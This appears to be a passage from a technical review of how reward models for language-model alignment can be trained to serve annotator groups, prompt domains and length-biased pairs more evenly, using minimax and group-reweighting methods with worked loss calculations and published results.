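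The two groups in the main version of these tests do not disagree. As printed, the formulas give both groups the same reward for every action, and only the order in which the policy receives the features differs. The groups do conflict in a version in the appendix, where the features are identical but the rewards differ, so the policy cannot tell the groups apart. When the groups were equal in size but differed in difficulty, the DPO form of the method had the lowest worst-group error in reward. A form with a squared loss overfitted and did worse than its ordinary counterpart.

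Ramesh and colleagues tested their method on real opinions using GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,554 multiple-choice survey questions with the share of each country's respondents who picked each option. The five groups were Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). For each question, they took a country's most popular option as the chosen answer and a random other option as the rejected one. They then trained Gemma-2B, a small open language model, on prompts that named the country.

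Over five random seeds, the robust method had a lower worst-group loss and a higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary training with the same squared loss, and it narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups. It shifted weight towards the second and fifth groups, which were already the hardest for the model before preference training. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan has the most data of the five, so the robust method would have been correcting for difficulty rather than a shortage of labels.

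The design also avoids most of the difficulties of grouping by demographics. Both methods saw the country's name, so neither had to fit opposing preferences with one score. Taking only the most popular option removes disagreement within each country, since a 51% majority produces the same label as a 95% majority. A tenth of the questions were held out for testing, so the accuracy for China is based on about 31 questions.

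A survey question can easily name a country, but an assistant that relies on group identity must know which group each user belongs to. The reward model also needs a group for every training prompt during reinforcement learning. *PRISM-X* (2026), which compares ways of personalising language models, gives an example of the input to a demographic method: a man aged 55 to 64, retired, never married, with vocational education and native English. Many users will not want to provide this information, and some will not fit any group in the training data.

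Even an accurate user profile may not match the preferences that the user applies when rating answers (*Drift*, 2025). *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) studied language models that imitate annotators after reading their demographic details. The details could improve agreement with the annotators when an attribute's subgroups associated the same words with a label. When the subgroups had opposite associations, agreement was worse for attributes that were easier to learn. This is discouraging, since opposed preferences are the main reason for supplying the group. However, the result comes from prompting, and a reward model trained on each group's own labels may do better.

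### A separate reward for each group

Another approach learns several reward models and then trains one assistant to satisfy all of them as far as possible, with no need to identify the user. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, motivate it with what they call an impossibility result. In the two-group example, average-loss training predicts 0.75, which misses group B's true share by 0.45 and group A's by 0.05. With two groups the error is always $(1-\eta_u)$ times the distance between them, where $\eta_u$ is the share of labels from group $u$. Their lemma turns this into a bound on the reward parameters,

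$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \ge \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}.$$

Here $\phi^*$ are the parameters fitted to everyone's labels together, and $\phi_u^*$ are those fitted to group $u$'s labels alone. $D$ limits the size of the features, and $\epsilon$ measures how much the group's preferences differ from the others' (0.5 in the example). A second bound covers an assistant trained on the shared reward. The gap between this assistant and the best one for group $u$, measured by that group's own reward, also grows with $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$.

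The theorem, which is narrower than its name suggests, shows that one reward fitted to pooled labels cannot be optimal for a group with distinctive preferences. Replacing $\eta_u$ with a larger weight can still improve the shared reward for that group. In the example, the minimax weights of 0.4 and 0.6 change the errors to 0.3 for group A and 0.2 for group B.

The method groups annotators by their choices and does not use demographic labels. It starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the model that gives the highest probability to that annotator's choices. Each model then trains on the choices of its assigned annotators, and the two steps repeat until the assignments stop changing. Finally, the assistant trains against whichever reward model currently gives it the lowest average reward. This last step compares scores from different models, but the Bradley–Terry loss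 leaves each model's zero point arbitrary, so a developer would first have to put the scores on a common scale.

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. A simulated majority of 80% preferred positive reviews, and the other 20% preferred short ones. With a single reward, the model wrote positive but long reviews, while the new method produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two groups were easy to reconcile because neither cared about the other's preference.

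In their larger experiments, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate annotators with contrasting preferences. They varied the ratio of majority to minority annotators and measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
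| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

A model with no information about the minority's preferences would be right about half the time. An accuracy of 42% suggests that the model had learned the majority's preferences, which were often the opposite of the minority's. Yet with equal numbers of annotators from each group, one score predicted both groups' preferences fairly well, presumably because they agreed on many pairs. Moving from 10:1 to 1:1 raised accuracy by 28 points for the minority and lowered it by about 5 for the majority. Reweighting a 10:1 dataset would probably raise minority accuracy by less, since the dataset would still contain few minority annotators.

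Chakraborty and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter assistant, Tulu2-7B, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the starting model. The table gives the win rate according to the minority group for three pairs of tastes.

| Pair of tastes | Single reward, 10:1 | Single reward, 1:1 | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| Second | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
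| Third | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

Balancing the annotators raised the win rate by 7 to 8 points, and learning separate rewards raised it by another 2 to 8. However, the evaluation had only 50 prompts, and a win rate based on 50 comparisons has a standard error of about 7 points, so the benefit of separate rewards over a balanced single reward is uncertain. It is also uncertain how well that benefit would carry over to people, because GPT-4's simulated annotators were consistent enough for the algorithm to sort all of them correctly within four rounds.

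### Do reward models serve some groups worse?

The best evidence from real users comes from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and about 1,500 people around the world. Participants rated up to four answers to the same opening prompt from 1 to 100 (*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, 2026). *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) turned such ratings into pairs and measured how often nine existing reward models ordered a pair as the user had. For each attribute, it then calculated the difference in agreement between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement. The table shows seven of the paper's nine attributes and counts the models for which a chi-squared test gave p < 0.05.

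| Attribute | Smallest gap (points) | Largest gap (points) | Models with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 | 8 of 9 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 | 4 of 9 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 | 9 of 9 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Education | 2.5 | 6.0 | 2 of 9 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 | 4 of 9 |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 | 8 of 9 |

Religion has the largest gaps between the highest and lowest group averages, but this measure exaggerates them. The study distinguishes ten religious groups and three genders, and the range of ten noisy averages will usually be larger than the range of three. For one model, FsfairX-LLaMA3, the gap is 10.0 points for religion and 7.3 for location, yet the statistical evidence of a difference is much stronger for location. The p-values are probably too small, because the test treats pairs as independent even though each user supplied many of them.

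A gap in agreement can have several causes. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so a group may have low agreement because its members asked about harder subjects, rated less consistently, or wanted different answers. A survey taken before the conversations gives some support for the last explanation. Participants rated how much they valued qualities such as creativity, factuality and safety, and Li and colleagues found the clearest differences by religion, location and ethnicity. Black and African participants, for instance, gave more importance to creativity, diversity and personalisation. But as in the X-ray experiment of Alloula and colleagues, a gap between groups can also come from a misleading attribute that grouping by demographics does not address.

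Li and colleagues also tried to fix the models without using group weights. They asked language models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each demographic group would. They then fine-tuned reward models to give these answers similar scores across groups, with a penalty for moving far from the original parameters. For a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the average gap in agreement fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points. Its accuracy on standard tests also fell, from 91.6 to 81.8 on chat, 84.9 to 73.9 on hard chat, 92.7 to 87.5 on safety and 94.5 to 86.1 on reasoning.

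This fairness target has the same weakness as the minimax tie. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would meet it perfectly and be useless, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They also report that agreement improved for groups the models had served badly and could fall slightly for others, so the smaller gap is partly a real gain. But the training pairs came from a language model's simulation of how, say, a Buddhist would answer, which may be a stereotype.

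Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, report unfairness in all eight reward models they tested, but their groups are academic fields. They collected 2,000 paper titles and abstracts from each of eight fields, including physics, economics and computer science. Each prompt asked for an abstract to fit a title, and the answer was the real abstract. They assumed that experts' abstracts are equally good in every field, so they expected equal average scores. For every model, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields had significantly different averages.

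Equal averages across fields are a doubtful test for Bradley–Terry models, because their scores are comparable only between answers to the same prompt. The differences are statistically significant, but with 16,000 abstracts even small differences can be. The published test statistics imply that field explains between about 3% and 18% of the variation in scores, depending on the model.

Song and colleagues conclude that better reward models are fairer, because the two highest-ranked models on a standard leaderboard had the smallest gaps relative to their average score. However, adding a constant to all scores changes that measure. The top-ranked model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, was the second least equal of the eight on the test statistic. The benchmark measures how scores vary with the subject of a prompt more than how well they match different people's preferences.

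### How much disagreement is demographic?

Separating differences between people from differences between prompts requires many people to judge the same answers. PRISM was not designed for this, and *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) notes that its sample still leans towards young, white and educated people. The DICES datasets are better suited. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes more than 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 conversations with a chatbot. In the part that *GRASP* (2023) uses to study disagreement between groups, the same 104 people from the United States rated all 350 conversations. However, they judged whether each conversation was safe rather than choosing between two answers. *DICES Dataset* also cautions that sincere disagreement remains hard to distinguish from rater error, poor task design or unclear conversations.

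Differences between texts often matter more than differences between annotators' groups. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) predicted whether a language model's label would match an annotator's from the annotator's gender, race and education, the choice of model and prompt, and how much people disagreed about the text. Disagreement about the text was by far the strongest predictor. The groups that models agreed with more often also varied by dataset, though the pattern within a dataset was mostly the same across models. A group that a reward model serves badly in one dataset may therefore not need extra weight in another.

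Demographics can still help where disagreement is high. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) tested a model with components that can specialise in different kinds of annotator. The model did especially well on datasets with high disagreement, and on toxicity ratings it beat the alternatives in every demographic group. On a dataset of politeness ratings, its components specialised most by race, which earlier work had found to be the strongest predictor of differences in the ratings. The model's input also included which individual made each rating, so the results do not isolate the effect of demographics.

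Some differences between groups may be differences in the style they prefer. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) used a language model to summarise the preferences of two PRISM groups as written principles. One group appeared to want concise answers, and the other often wanted more detail. The samples had only 30 and 80 pairs, and were limited to pairs in which the first group preferred Mistral-7B or the second rejected Llama-2-7B, so the principles may partly describe those two models. If the difference is real, though, a developer who treats all preference for length as a bias would override what one group wants.

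If a reward model agrees with users on, for illustration, 65% of pairs, even the 16.1-point gap that Li and colleagues found between religious groups can explain at most 2.8% of the variation in whether model and user agree. A 5-point gap can explain at most 0.3%. Small gaps do not prove that groups want the same things, however, because a model that gives both responses the same score whenever the groups disagree would serve opposed groups equally badly.

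A group can have a lot at stake even when demographics explain little of the disagreement. In the example with shares of 0.8 and 0.3, group membership explains only 12% of the variation in the labels, because group B is small and both groups are divided internally. An assistant that always gives answer 1 would still go against 70% of group B's labels. Although the share of disagreement that demographics explain is a good measure of how well they predict an individual's choice, it is a poor measure of how badly a shared reward treats a minority.

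### Named groups or none

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) object to dividing annotators into fixed groups at all. People's preferences change with context, and annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. In the two-group example, an assistant that knows a user belongs to group B will give answer 2, which 30% of that group's labels reject. Defining groups by more traits might reduce this error, but it leaves fewer pairs to learn from for each group.

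One alternative to grouping by demographics is to train a small set of reward models that together reproduce the split among annotators, without recording who the annotators are. If 75% of annotators prefer answer 1 to answer 2, then reward models with 75% of the total weight should score answer 1 higher. The training data needs several people's votes on each pair of answers. The method trains one reward model on the vote shares, trains the next on the error that remains, and adjusts the weights after each addition.

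Halpern and colleagues tried this on four datasets, three with human votes and one with simulated votes. Two to four reward models were enough to match the vote shares better than any single model that always sides with one answer. Such a model is easy to beat because it can only predict 0% or 100%, whereas a single ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 75% by giving one answer a reward lead of $\ln 3$. The advantage of several reward models is that each can train its own assistant, so minority views survive the later stage that turns such a lead into near certainty.

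Without group labels, however, nobody can tell whose views are represented. A 75% vote for answer 1 could come from groups that are all split 75 to 25, or from group A split 80 to 20 and group B split 30 to 70. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that vote shares alone cannot distinguish such cases. An assistant that samples from the calibrated set gives answer 1 three times in four, even to group B, which prefers it only 30% of the time. A developer who promises that a product will work for a particular group needs that group's labels at least to check the promise, even if the group's members vary widely.

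In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) make a formal case for giving named groups their own weights. They consider a developer who can afford human labels for only some comparisons and uses a language model's guesses for the rest. Suppose two people each have ten comparisons, the budget covers ten labels, and the guesses have an average squared error of 0.30 for the first person and 0.35 for the second. Spending the whole budget on the second person improves the average most, but leaves the first with an error of 0.30. If the application requires perfect labels for the first person and allows an error of up to 0.40 for the second, spending the whole budget on the first person meets both requirements. Maximising the average leads to that allocation only if the first person gets more than 1.17 times the second's weight.

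Ding and colleagues prove more generally that whenever some allocation of the budget meets every group's requirement, positive group weights exist for which at least one best allocation meets them all. In experiments with simulated people, human labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the average gap between training on guesses and training on correct labels, with extra weight on a target group and on people whom the guesses represented badly. The target group was a random tenth of the population, so these experiments do not show that demographic groups are the right ones to choose.

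The theorem also assumes that all the requirements can be met at once. In the paper's setting they often can, because each person has separate labels and the model reads that person's profile. A shared reward model may not be able to meet them all. In the two-group example, a model that gives both groups the same score cannot achieve a loss below 0.65 for both A and B under any choice of weights, because the worst-group loss never falls below 0.693. A model that takes the group as an input can meet this requirement, with losses of 0.500 and 0.611.

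## What does grouping by prompt domain achieve?

Preference data usually comes as several separate datasets, perhaps one of programming questions, one of harmful requests and one of everyday conversation. The dataset's name can therefore serve as the group label for every pair in it, without extra annotation. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) labelled their training pairs this way in *RM-OPD*, with 25,000 for mathematics, 24,201 for code and 24,885 for safety. Benchmarks use similar categories. RewardBench, a common test of reward models, reports separate results for chat, reasoning (which includes mathematics and code) and safety, so a developer can easily see which category has improved.

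Grouping by domain also avoids the conflict between annotators who want different answers to the same prompt. Few prompts belong to two domains, and the reward model takes the prompt as input, so it can reward working code in one domain and a sensible refusal in another. With enough data and capacity, it could reach its lowest possible loss in every domain at once. Domain weights can correct a poor fit in a domain that supplies too few of the pairs or competes with other domains for the same parameters.

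### How one domain loses out

If safety supplies 2% of the pairs, average-loss training gains little by improving on them. Competition for parameters can hurt even a large domain. Let $g_d$ be the gradient of domain $d$'s loss and $\lambda_d$ its weight. After a small training step of size $\eta$, the loss of domain $e$ changes by about

$$\Delta L_e \approx -\eta \sum_{d=1}^{K} \lambda_d\,(g_d \cdot g_e).$$

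The sum includes $e$ itself. For any other domain $d$, the dot product $g_d \cdot g_e$ is positive when $d$'s update also helps $e$, and negative when it hurts $e$. If $d$ and $e$ are the only domains and each has a weight of 0.5, with $g_e \cdot g_e = 1$ and $g_d \cdot g_e = -0.4$, the loss of $e$ falls by $0.3\eta$. Without interference, it would fall by $0.5\eta$. Raising the weight of $e$ to 0.75 increases the fall to $0.65\eta$, but makes the update worse for $d$.

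Su and colleagues looked for this interference in generative reward models, which write a critique of two answers and then name the better one. They trained these models with the reinforcement learning method from DeepSeekMath, adding one domain at a time. The table shows accuracy averaged over four test sets per domain.

| Training data | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 73.70% | 62.93% | 59.91% |
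| Mathematics | 83.87% | 68.57% | 56.25% |
| Mathematics and code | 84.71% | 70.50% | 55.73% |
| All three | 81.76% | 71.75% | 75.15% |
| A separate specialist for each domain | 86.91% | 74.05% | 76.38% |

Training on mathematics helped with code and hurt safety. Adding the safety data then lowered the mathematics score by about 3 points, which Su and colleagues attribute to interference. But the model trained only on mathematics and the mathematics specialist also differ by 3 points, even though they appear to have had the same data and training method, so other details of a training run can produce a difference this large.

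### Unequal loss floors

The main difficulty with minimax training over domains is that annotators agree more in some domains than in others. Suppose that in every pair of a domain, a share $q$ of annotators would prefer the same answer. The best a model can do is to predict $q$, which gives the domain a loss floor of

$$-q \ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q).$$

The table illustrates this for two domains. The agreement rates are invented, but a difference between the domains is plausible because people can often settle a question about code by running the code, while much of what makes a conversation good is a matter of taste.

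| Domain | Agreement | Best lead for the preferred answer | Loss floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 95% | 2.94 | 0.199 |
| Chat | 65% | 0.62 | 0.647 |

Even a perfect model of chat preferences has a loss of 0.647, only slightly better than the 0.693 of a coin flip. Once the model reaches that floor, chat remains the worst group as long as the loss on code is lower. The model can achieve this by scoring the better code answer just over 0.10 higher, which corresponds to a 53% probability of preferring it. The worst-group loss is then as low as it can go, although the model has learned almost nothing about code.

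The group weights keep changing after both domains reach their floors. In the algorithm of Ramesh and colleagues, the ratio of chat's weight to code's grows on average by a factor of $\exp\big(\eta_\alpha(0.647-0.199)\big)$ per step. With $\eta_\alpha = 0.01$ and equal weights at the start, chat has about 99% of the weight after 1,000 steps, though the model has nothing more to learn there. The extra weight encourages a large model to lower its training loss on chat by memorising individual labels.

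### Subtracting a baseline

The usual remedy is to compare each domain with what is achievable in that domain. If $b_g$ is an estimate of the loss floor of group $g$, training minimises the largest excess loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_\alpha \sum_{g=1}^{K} \alpha_g \big[L_g(\theta) - b_g\big].$$

In the example, a model with a loss of 0.647 in both domains has no excess loss on chat and an excess of about 0.45 on code. The weight now moves to code, where the model can still improve.

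Oren, Sagawa and colleagues introduced this correction for language models in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019). They wanted a model trained on a mixture of news and restaurant reviews to work well on the reviews alone. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, where lower is better. Perplexity on the reviews was 32 when the model was trained only on reviews and 43 when news made up 90% of the training sentences.

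The method automatically sorts sentences into ten topics, limits how far each topic's share can grow, and subtracts an estimated floor from each topic's loss. It lowered perplexity by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training on the mixture of news and reviews. Without the subtraction, training focused almost entirely on news, which is less predictable than reviews, and the model did badly on reviews.

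To estimate the floors, Oren and colleagues fitted each topic with a very simple model that predicts each word from the one before it. Its losses were well above the true floors, but this matters only if the error is larger for some topics than for others. Subtracting an extra 0.3 from every topic's loss, for example, does not change which topic has the largest excess.

In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) use excess loss to decide how much text from each domain to include when training a large language model. They first train a small reference model on all the domains. They then train a second small model with group DRO on its excess loss relative to the reference, and average the group weights over the whole run. Finally, they train the large model in the ordinary way, using the averaged weights as the domain proportions in its training data.

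The method used models with 280 million parameters to choose a mixture of 22 domains for training a model with 8 billion. The larger model matched the accuracy of one trained on the default mixture in 2.6 times fewer steps, and finished 6.5 points higher on a set of question-answering and word-prediction tasks. General web text rose from 11% to 61% of the mixture, and medical papers from PubMed Central fell from 11% to 0.5%, but predictions still improved in every domain. Xie and colleagues suggest this happened because very predictable and very unpredictable text both need few examples, which leaves more room for moderately predictable text that also helps with other domains.

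### When the baseline is wrong

A developer could estimate the floor for preference pairs by having several people label the same pairs. The developer would need to measure agreement separately for each pair. If annotators split 50 to 50 on half the chat pairs and 80 to 20 on the other half, the floor is 0.597, but calculating it from the average agreement of 65% would give 0.647.

A baseline that is easier to obtain is the held-out loss of a reference reward model trained on that domain alone. Suppose the main model has a loss of 0.40 on code and 0.70 on chat, and its true excess loss is 0.20 on code and 0.05 on chat. Code should then get more weight. But if the code reference had too little data and only reached a loss of 0.38, the measured excess on code is 0.02. A good chat reference with a loss of 0.65 gives a measured excess of 0.05, so chat gets more weight instead. The domains with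 the least data tend to have the worst references, and they are often the ones a developer is trying to protect.

A single reference model trained on all the domains may also do poorly on the same domain as an ordinarily trained model. Xie and colleagues therefore also tried repeating their method, using the weights from each round to train the next reference model. On a dataset of eight domains, the first round's weights did about as well as equal weights, and the second round's did about as well as weights that earlier researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

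The results can also depend on the size of the small models. When Xie and colleagues used 1-billion-parameter models, a different collection of web pages gained the most weight. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) criticises the method because its weights can oscillate so much that finding a stable mixture may require a large part of the training data.

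With preference pairs, setting negative excess losses to zero before averaging can again make noisy domains look as if they need more weight. Xie and colleagues do this because their group DRO algorithm is designed for non-negative losses. Suppose 65% of chat labels match the majority preference, and a reward model scores the majority's answer 1.0 above the alternative, while a perfect reference scores it 0.62 above. The model's loss is lower than the reference's on the pairs that match the majority and higher on the rest, and its true average excess loss is 0.016. Setting the negative values to zero pair by pair raises that average to 0.092. Averaging over the domain before setting negative values to zero avoids the problem.

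### Fixed weights for domains

Su and colleagues give the most direct evidence for domain reweighting in reward models. Their final model learns from every token of its critiques, and mathematics critiques are much longer than the others, so they weight each domain by its target share, one third, divided by its actual share of the tokens. These weights are not minimax, because they do not depend on the losses and so give no extra weight to a domain where the model does badly.

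| | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 63.3% | 22.0% | 14.8% |
| Weight implied by that share | 0.53 | 1.52 | 2.26 |
| Accuracy with reweighting | 86.02% | 73.85% | 78.60% |
| Accuracy without reweighting | 86.11% | 70.42% | 76.13% |

Reweighting improved code and safety with almost no loss in mathematics. Scores rose on all four safety tests, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. The 3.4-point code gain is less certain, because 2.4 of those points come from seven more correct answers on a 73-question test. On the largest code test, with 8,866 examples, accuracy was 71.3% with reweighting and 71.4% without.

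A Bradley–Terry reward model has one loss per pair, regardless of answer length. Sampling equal numbers of pairs from each domain would therefore give the equal shares that Su and colleagues had to restore. Their experiment supports balancing the domains, but it does not show whether adjusting the domains' weights according to their losses would work better.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses a worst-case objective for Bradley–Terry reward models, but without domain groups. The objective protects against any change in the data up to a set distance $\rho$, measured by total variation, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. On RewardBench, $\rho = 0.2$ worked best, and larger values did worse because they guard against too many unlikely changes. The improvement was especially clear in reasoning,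 where one subset gained 23.4%. This suggests that worst-case training can help a weak domain without domain labels.

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses data weighting in Bradley–Terry reward models to train specialised models from mixed data. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* applies group DRO to a language model, with difficulty groups that change as the model improves. None of these works trains a Bradley–Terry reward model with group DRO over prompt domains, so the case for doing so rests on results from language modelling and the arithmetic of loss floors.

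### Separate models for each domain

If domains interfere, a developer could train a separate reward model for each. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) compared three specialist models with a single model trained on all the data, each with 400 million parameters.

| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists, 400 million each | 78.8% | 91.2% | 89.3% | 86.4% |
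| One model for all domains, 400 million | 71.0% | 76.7% | 79.2% | 75.6% |
| Three specialists, 150 million each | 73.5% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 78.4% |

The larger specialists have three times as many parameters in total as the single model, but the smaller ones have only slightly more and still did better than it overall, so capacity is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Part of the gap may come from tuning, since Pan could choose the best training settings for each specialist separately. The reasoning specialists, for instance, used DoRA, which changes only a small part of the network. These models read both answers together and pick one instead of scoring each one separately. Pan tried to combine the specialists by averaging their parameters, but the averaged model did not work well across all the domains.

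Su and colleagues had more success combining specialists by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others. Their final model, the student, writes a critique, and the specialist for the prompt's domain calculates the probability it would have given each token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. The token weights in the earlier table apply to this stage.

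The table gives average accuracy over 16 test sets for two starting models of 7 billion parameters.

| Starting model | Separate specialists | Mixed training | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 77.41% | 71.45% | 75.41% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 75.11% | 72.72% | 76.06% |

The student closed about two thirds of the gap between mixed training and the specialists in the first case, and outperformed the specialists in the second. These results are better evidence for separating domains during training than for any particular choice of group weights. Distillation depends on the quality of the specialists, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that the student copies the specialists' errors.

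Neither specialists nor group weights help with a domain that has no labelled pairs. Wu and Choudhury (2025) address this case in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* by making the model's internal representations of two domains hard to tell apart. One part of the network learns to distinguish labelled from unlabelled data, while the rest learns to make that distinction harder and to fit the labelled preferences. When they transferred preferences from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1%. But if the English labels favour long answers, that bias could transfer too.

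### Different score levels in different domains

In *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025) raise a different concern, that reward models give systematically higher scores in some domains. They trained a Bradley–Terry model on a dataset with separate pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness and averaged its scores.

| Category | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Difference |
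|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −1.39 | −2.26 | 0.87 |
| Harmlessness | −4.15 | −5.23 | 1.08 |

The rejected answers in the helpfulness pairs scored 1.89 higher on average than the chosen answers in the harmlessness pairs. Ouyang and colleagues argue that an assistant trained on these scores will become more helpful but neglect harmlessness.

Group weights do not address this gap, because the Bradley–Terry loss does not depend on score levels. The gap is also not evidence that training neglected harmlessness, since the model correctly ranked 74.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 73.2% of the harmlessness pairs.

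Whether the gap causes trouble depends on how a developer uses the scores. It doesn't affect which of 16 answers to one prompt scores highest. But if the developer keeps the highest-scoring tenth of all answers to all prompts, most of them would come from the helpfulness prompts. In reinforcement learning, adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged, because the $Z(x)$ term in Rafailov and colleagues' formula absorbs it, though large differences in score level between prompts may still make training noisier.

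Ouyang and colleagues' remedy adds a term to the objective that favours equal score differences between chosen and rejected answers across categories. The scores in the two categories became more similar, and accuracy on RewardBench barely changed (78.4% compared with 78.1%). The new term also depends only on differences, so it can affect the levels only indirectly. Equal differences are also a questionable goal. In the earlier example, the best difference is 2.94 for code and 0.62 for chat, because annotators agree more about code. If only the levels are a problem, a developer can subtract each domain's average score from its scores after training, which does not change the ranking of answers to any prompt.

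### Shared biases and confused sources

Grouping by domain does little about a bias that all the domains share. If the longer answer wins 70% of code pairs, 65% of safety pairs and 75% of chat pairs, no group weights can bring the overall share below 65%, because it is a weighted average of the three. Excess loss does not reveal the problem either, because a reference model trained on the same pairs will also learn to favor longer answers.

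Length may well be such a bias. Su and colleagues wrote instructions for their mathematics, code and safety specialists to use while guiding the student, and told all three not to reward length for its own sake. The instructions raised average accuracy by 1.7 points, though they also covered much else, such as checking calculations and recognising harmless requests. To correct a length bias with group weights, a developer would have to include length in the partition, for example by splitting each domain by which answer is longer.

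Domains are also easy to confuse with the datasets they come from. Xie and colleagues' "domains" include Wikipedia, GitHub and the Enron emails, which are sources as much as subjects. In Su and colleagues' data, 97% of the mathematics pairs come from one mixture of problems filtered by an automatic checker. Most of the safety pairs come from datasets of harmful requests and of harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse. A difference in loss between mathematics and safety could therefore come from the subject, the way the labels were made or the style of the answers. Weighting safety more heavily also gives more weight to any labelling errors in the safety datasets.

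Using the dataset as the label also causes problems with prompts that belong to two domains. For example, a request for a program that secretly records keystrokes concerns both code and safety. Su and colleagues acknowledge that sending such a prompt to one specialist may mean ignoring criteria that matter in the other domain.

Comparing domains within a single dataset can separate subject from source, but Su and colleagues' data allows few such comparisons. The HelpSteer3 dataset supplies 5,004 code pairs but only 104 mathematics pairs. The Skywork collection covers all three domains, but its mathematics and safety pairs come from different original datasets. Comparing sources within a domain is easier, since four sources each supply more than 4,000 code pairs. If a reward model's excess loss varies more among those four sources than between code and safety, the developer has reason to group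 by source instead.

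## How should groups be built around a suspected bias such as length?

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 preference pairs, and the longer answer won in 800 of them. A reward model could then rank 80% of the pairs correctly by counting tokens, as Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM*. Grouping by annotator or domain will not fix this if the longer answer wins about equally often in every group. A developer who suspects a length bias can instead group the pairs by whether the chosen answer is longer or shorter than the rejected one. The 800 pairs in which it is longer are bias-aligned, and the 200 in which it is shorter are bias-conflicting.

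A toy reward model for length, like the one for bullets, uses only which answer is longer and scores that answer $m$ higher than the other. Its loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ on bias-aligned pairs and $\ln(1+e^{m})$ on bias-conflicting pairs.

| Training | Lead for the longer answer | Loss, bias-aligned | Loss, bias-conflicting | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss | $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.500 |
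| Minimax, grouped by sign | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The worst-group loss is lowest when both groups have the same loss, as with annotator groups that prefer opposite answers. Here, that happens when the model ignores length. The two groups then have equal weights, so one bias-conflicting pair counts as much as four bias-aligned ones.

A real reward model also uses the content of the answers. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) analyses a linear classifier with one useful feature, which helps equally in both groups, and one misleading feature, which helps in one group and hurts by the same amount in the other. The worst group's error is lowest when the misleading feature has zero weight. If each feature has a strength of one standard deviation, a classifier that weights them equally has an error rate of 8% in the group where the misleading feature helps and 50%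 in the other. Dropping the misleading feature gives 16% in both groups.

### Why length alone is not enough

Preference datasets usually store the chosen answer first, which makes it easy to miss that the sign of the length difference depends on the label. Suppose the dataset instead stored the answers as A and B, in the random order annotators saw them. Grouping the pairs by whether A or B is longer would use length but ignore the label. The longer answer would win about 80% of the time in both groups, so no choice of group weights could change that rate.

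For classifiers, combining the label with the misleading attribute typically makes four groups, as in the work of Jo and colleagues. The same approach would split preference pairs by whether response A is longer than response B and whether A won. But swapping A and B changes neither the content of a pair nor its loss, so the four groups reduce to two, one where the longer response won and one where the shorter response won.

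Grouping pairs by finer measures of length does not help if the groups don't also depend on the label. A developer could sort the pairs into ten bins by the total length of both answers, or by the difference in their lengths. If the longer answer wins 80% of the pairs in every bin, the toy model's best lead is still $\ln 4$, however the bins are weighted.

### Bins with unequal shares

In practice, the share probably varies with the gap. The table shows three bins of equal size, with invented numbers.

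| Gap in length | Longer answer wins | Best lead for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 55% | 0.20 |
| 110 words | 75% | 1.10 |
| 220 words | 90% | 2.20 |

The toy model must use one lead for all three bins. Average-loss training sets it to 1.01, and minimax training lowers it to 0.20 because the first bin has the highest loss at any positive lead. Minimax training puts all the weight on that bin, a third of the data, although the lower lead looks like a partial success.

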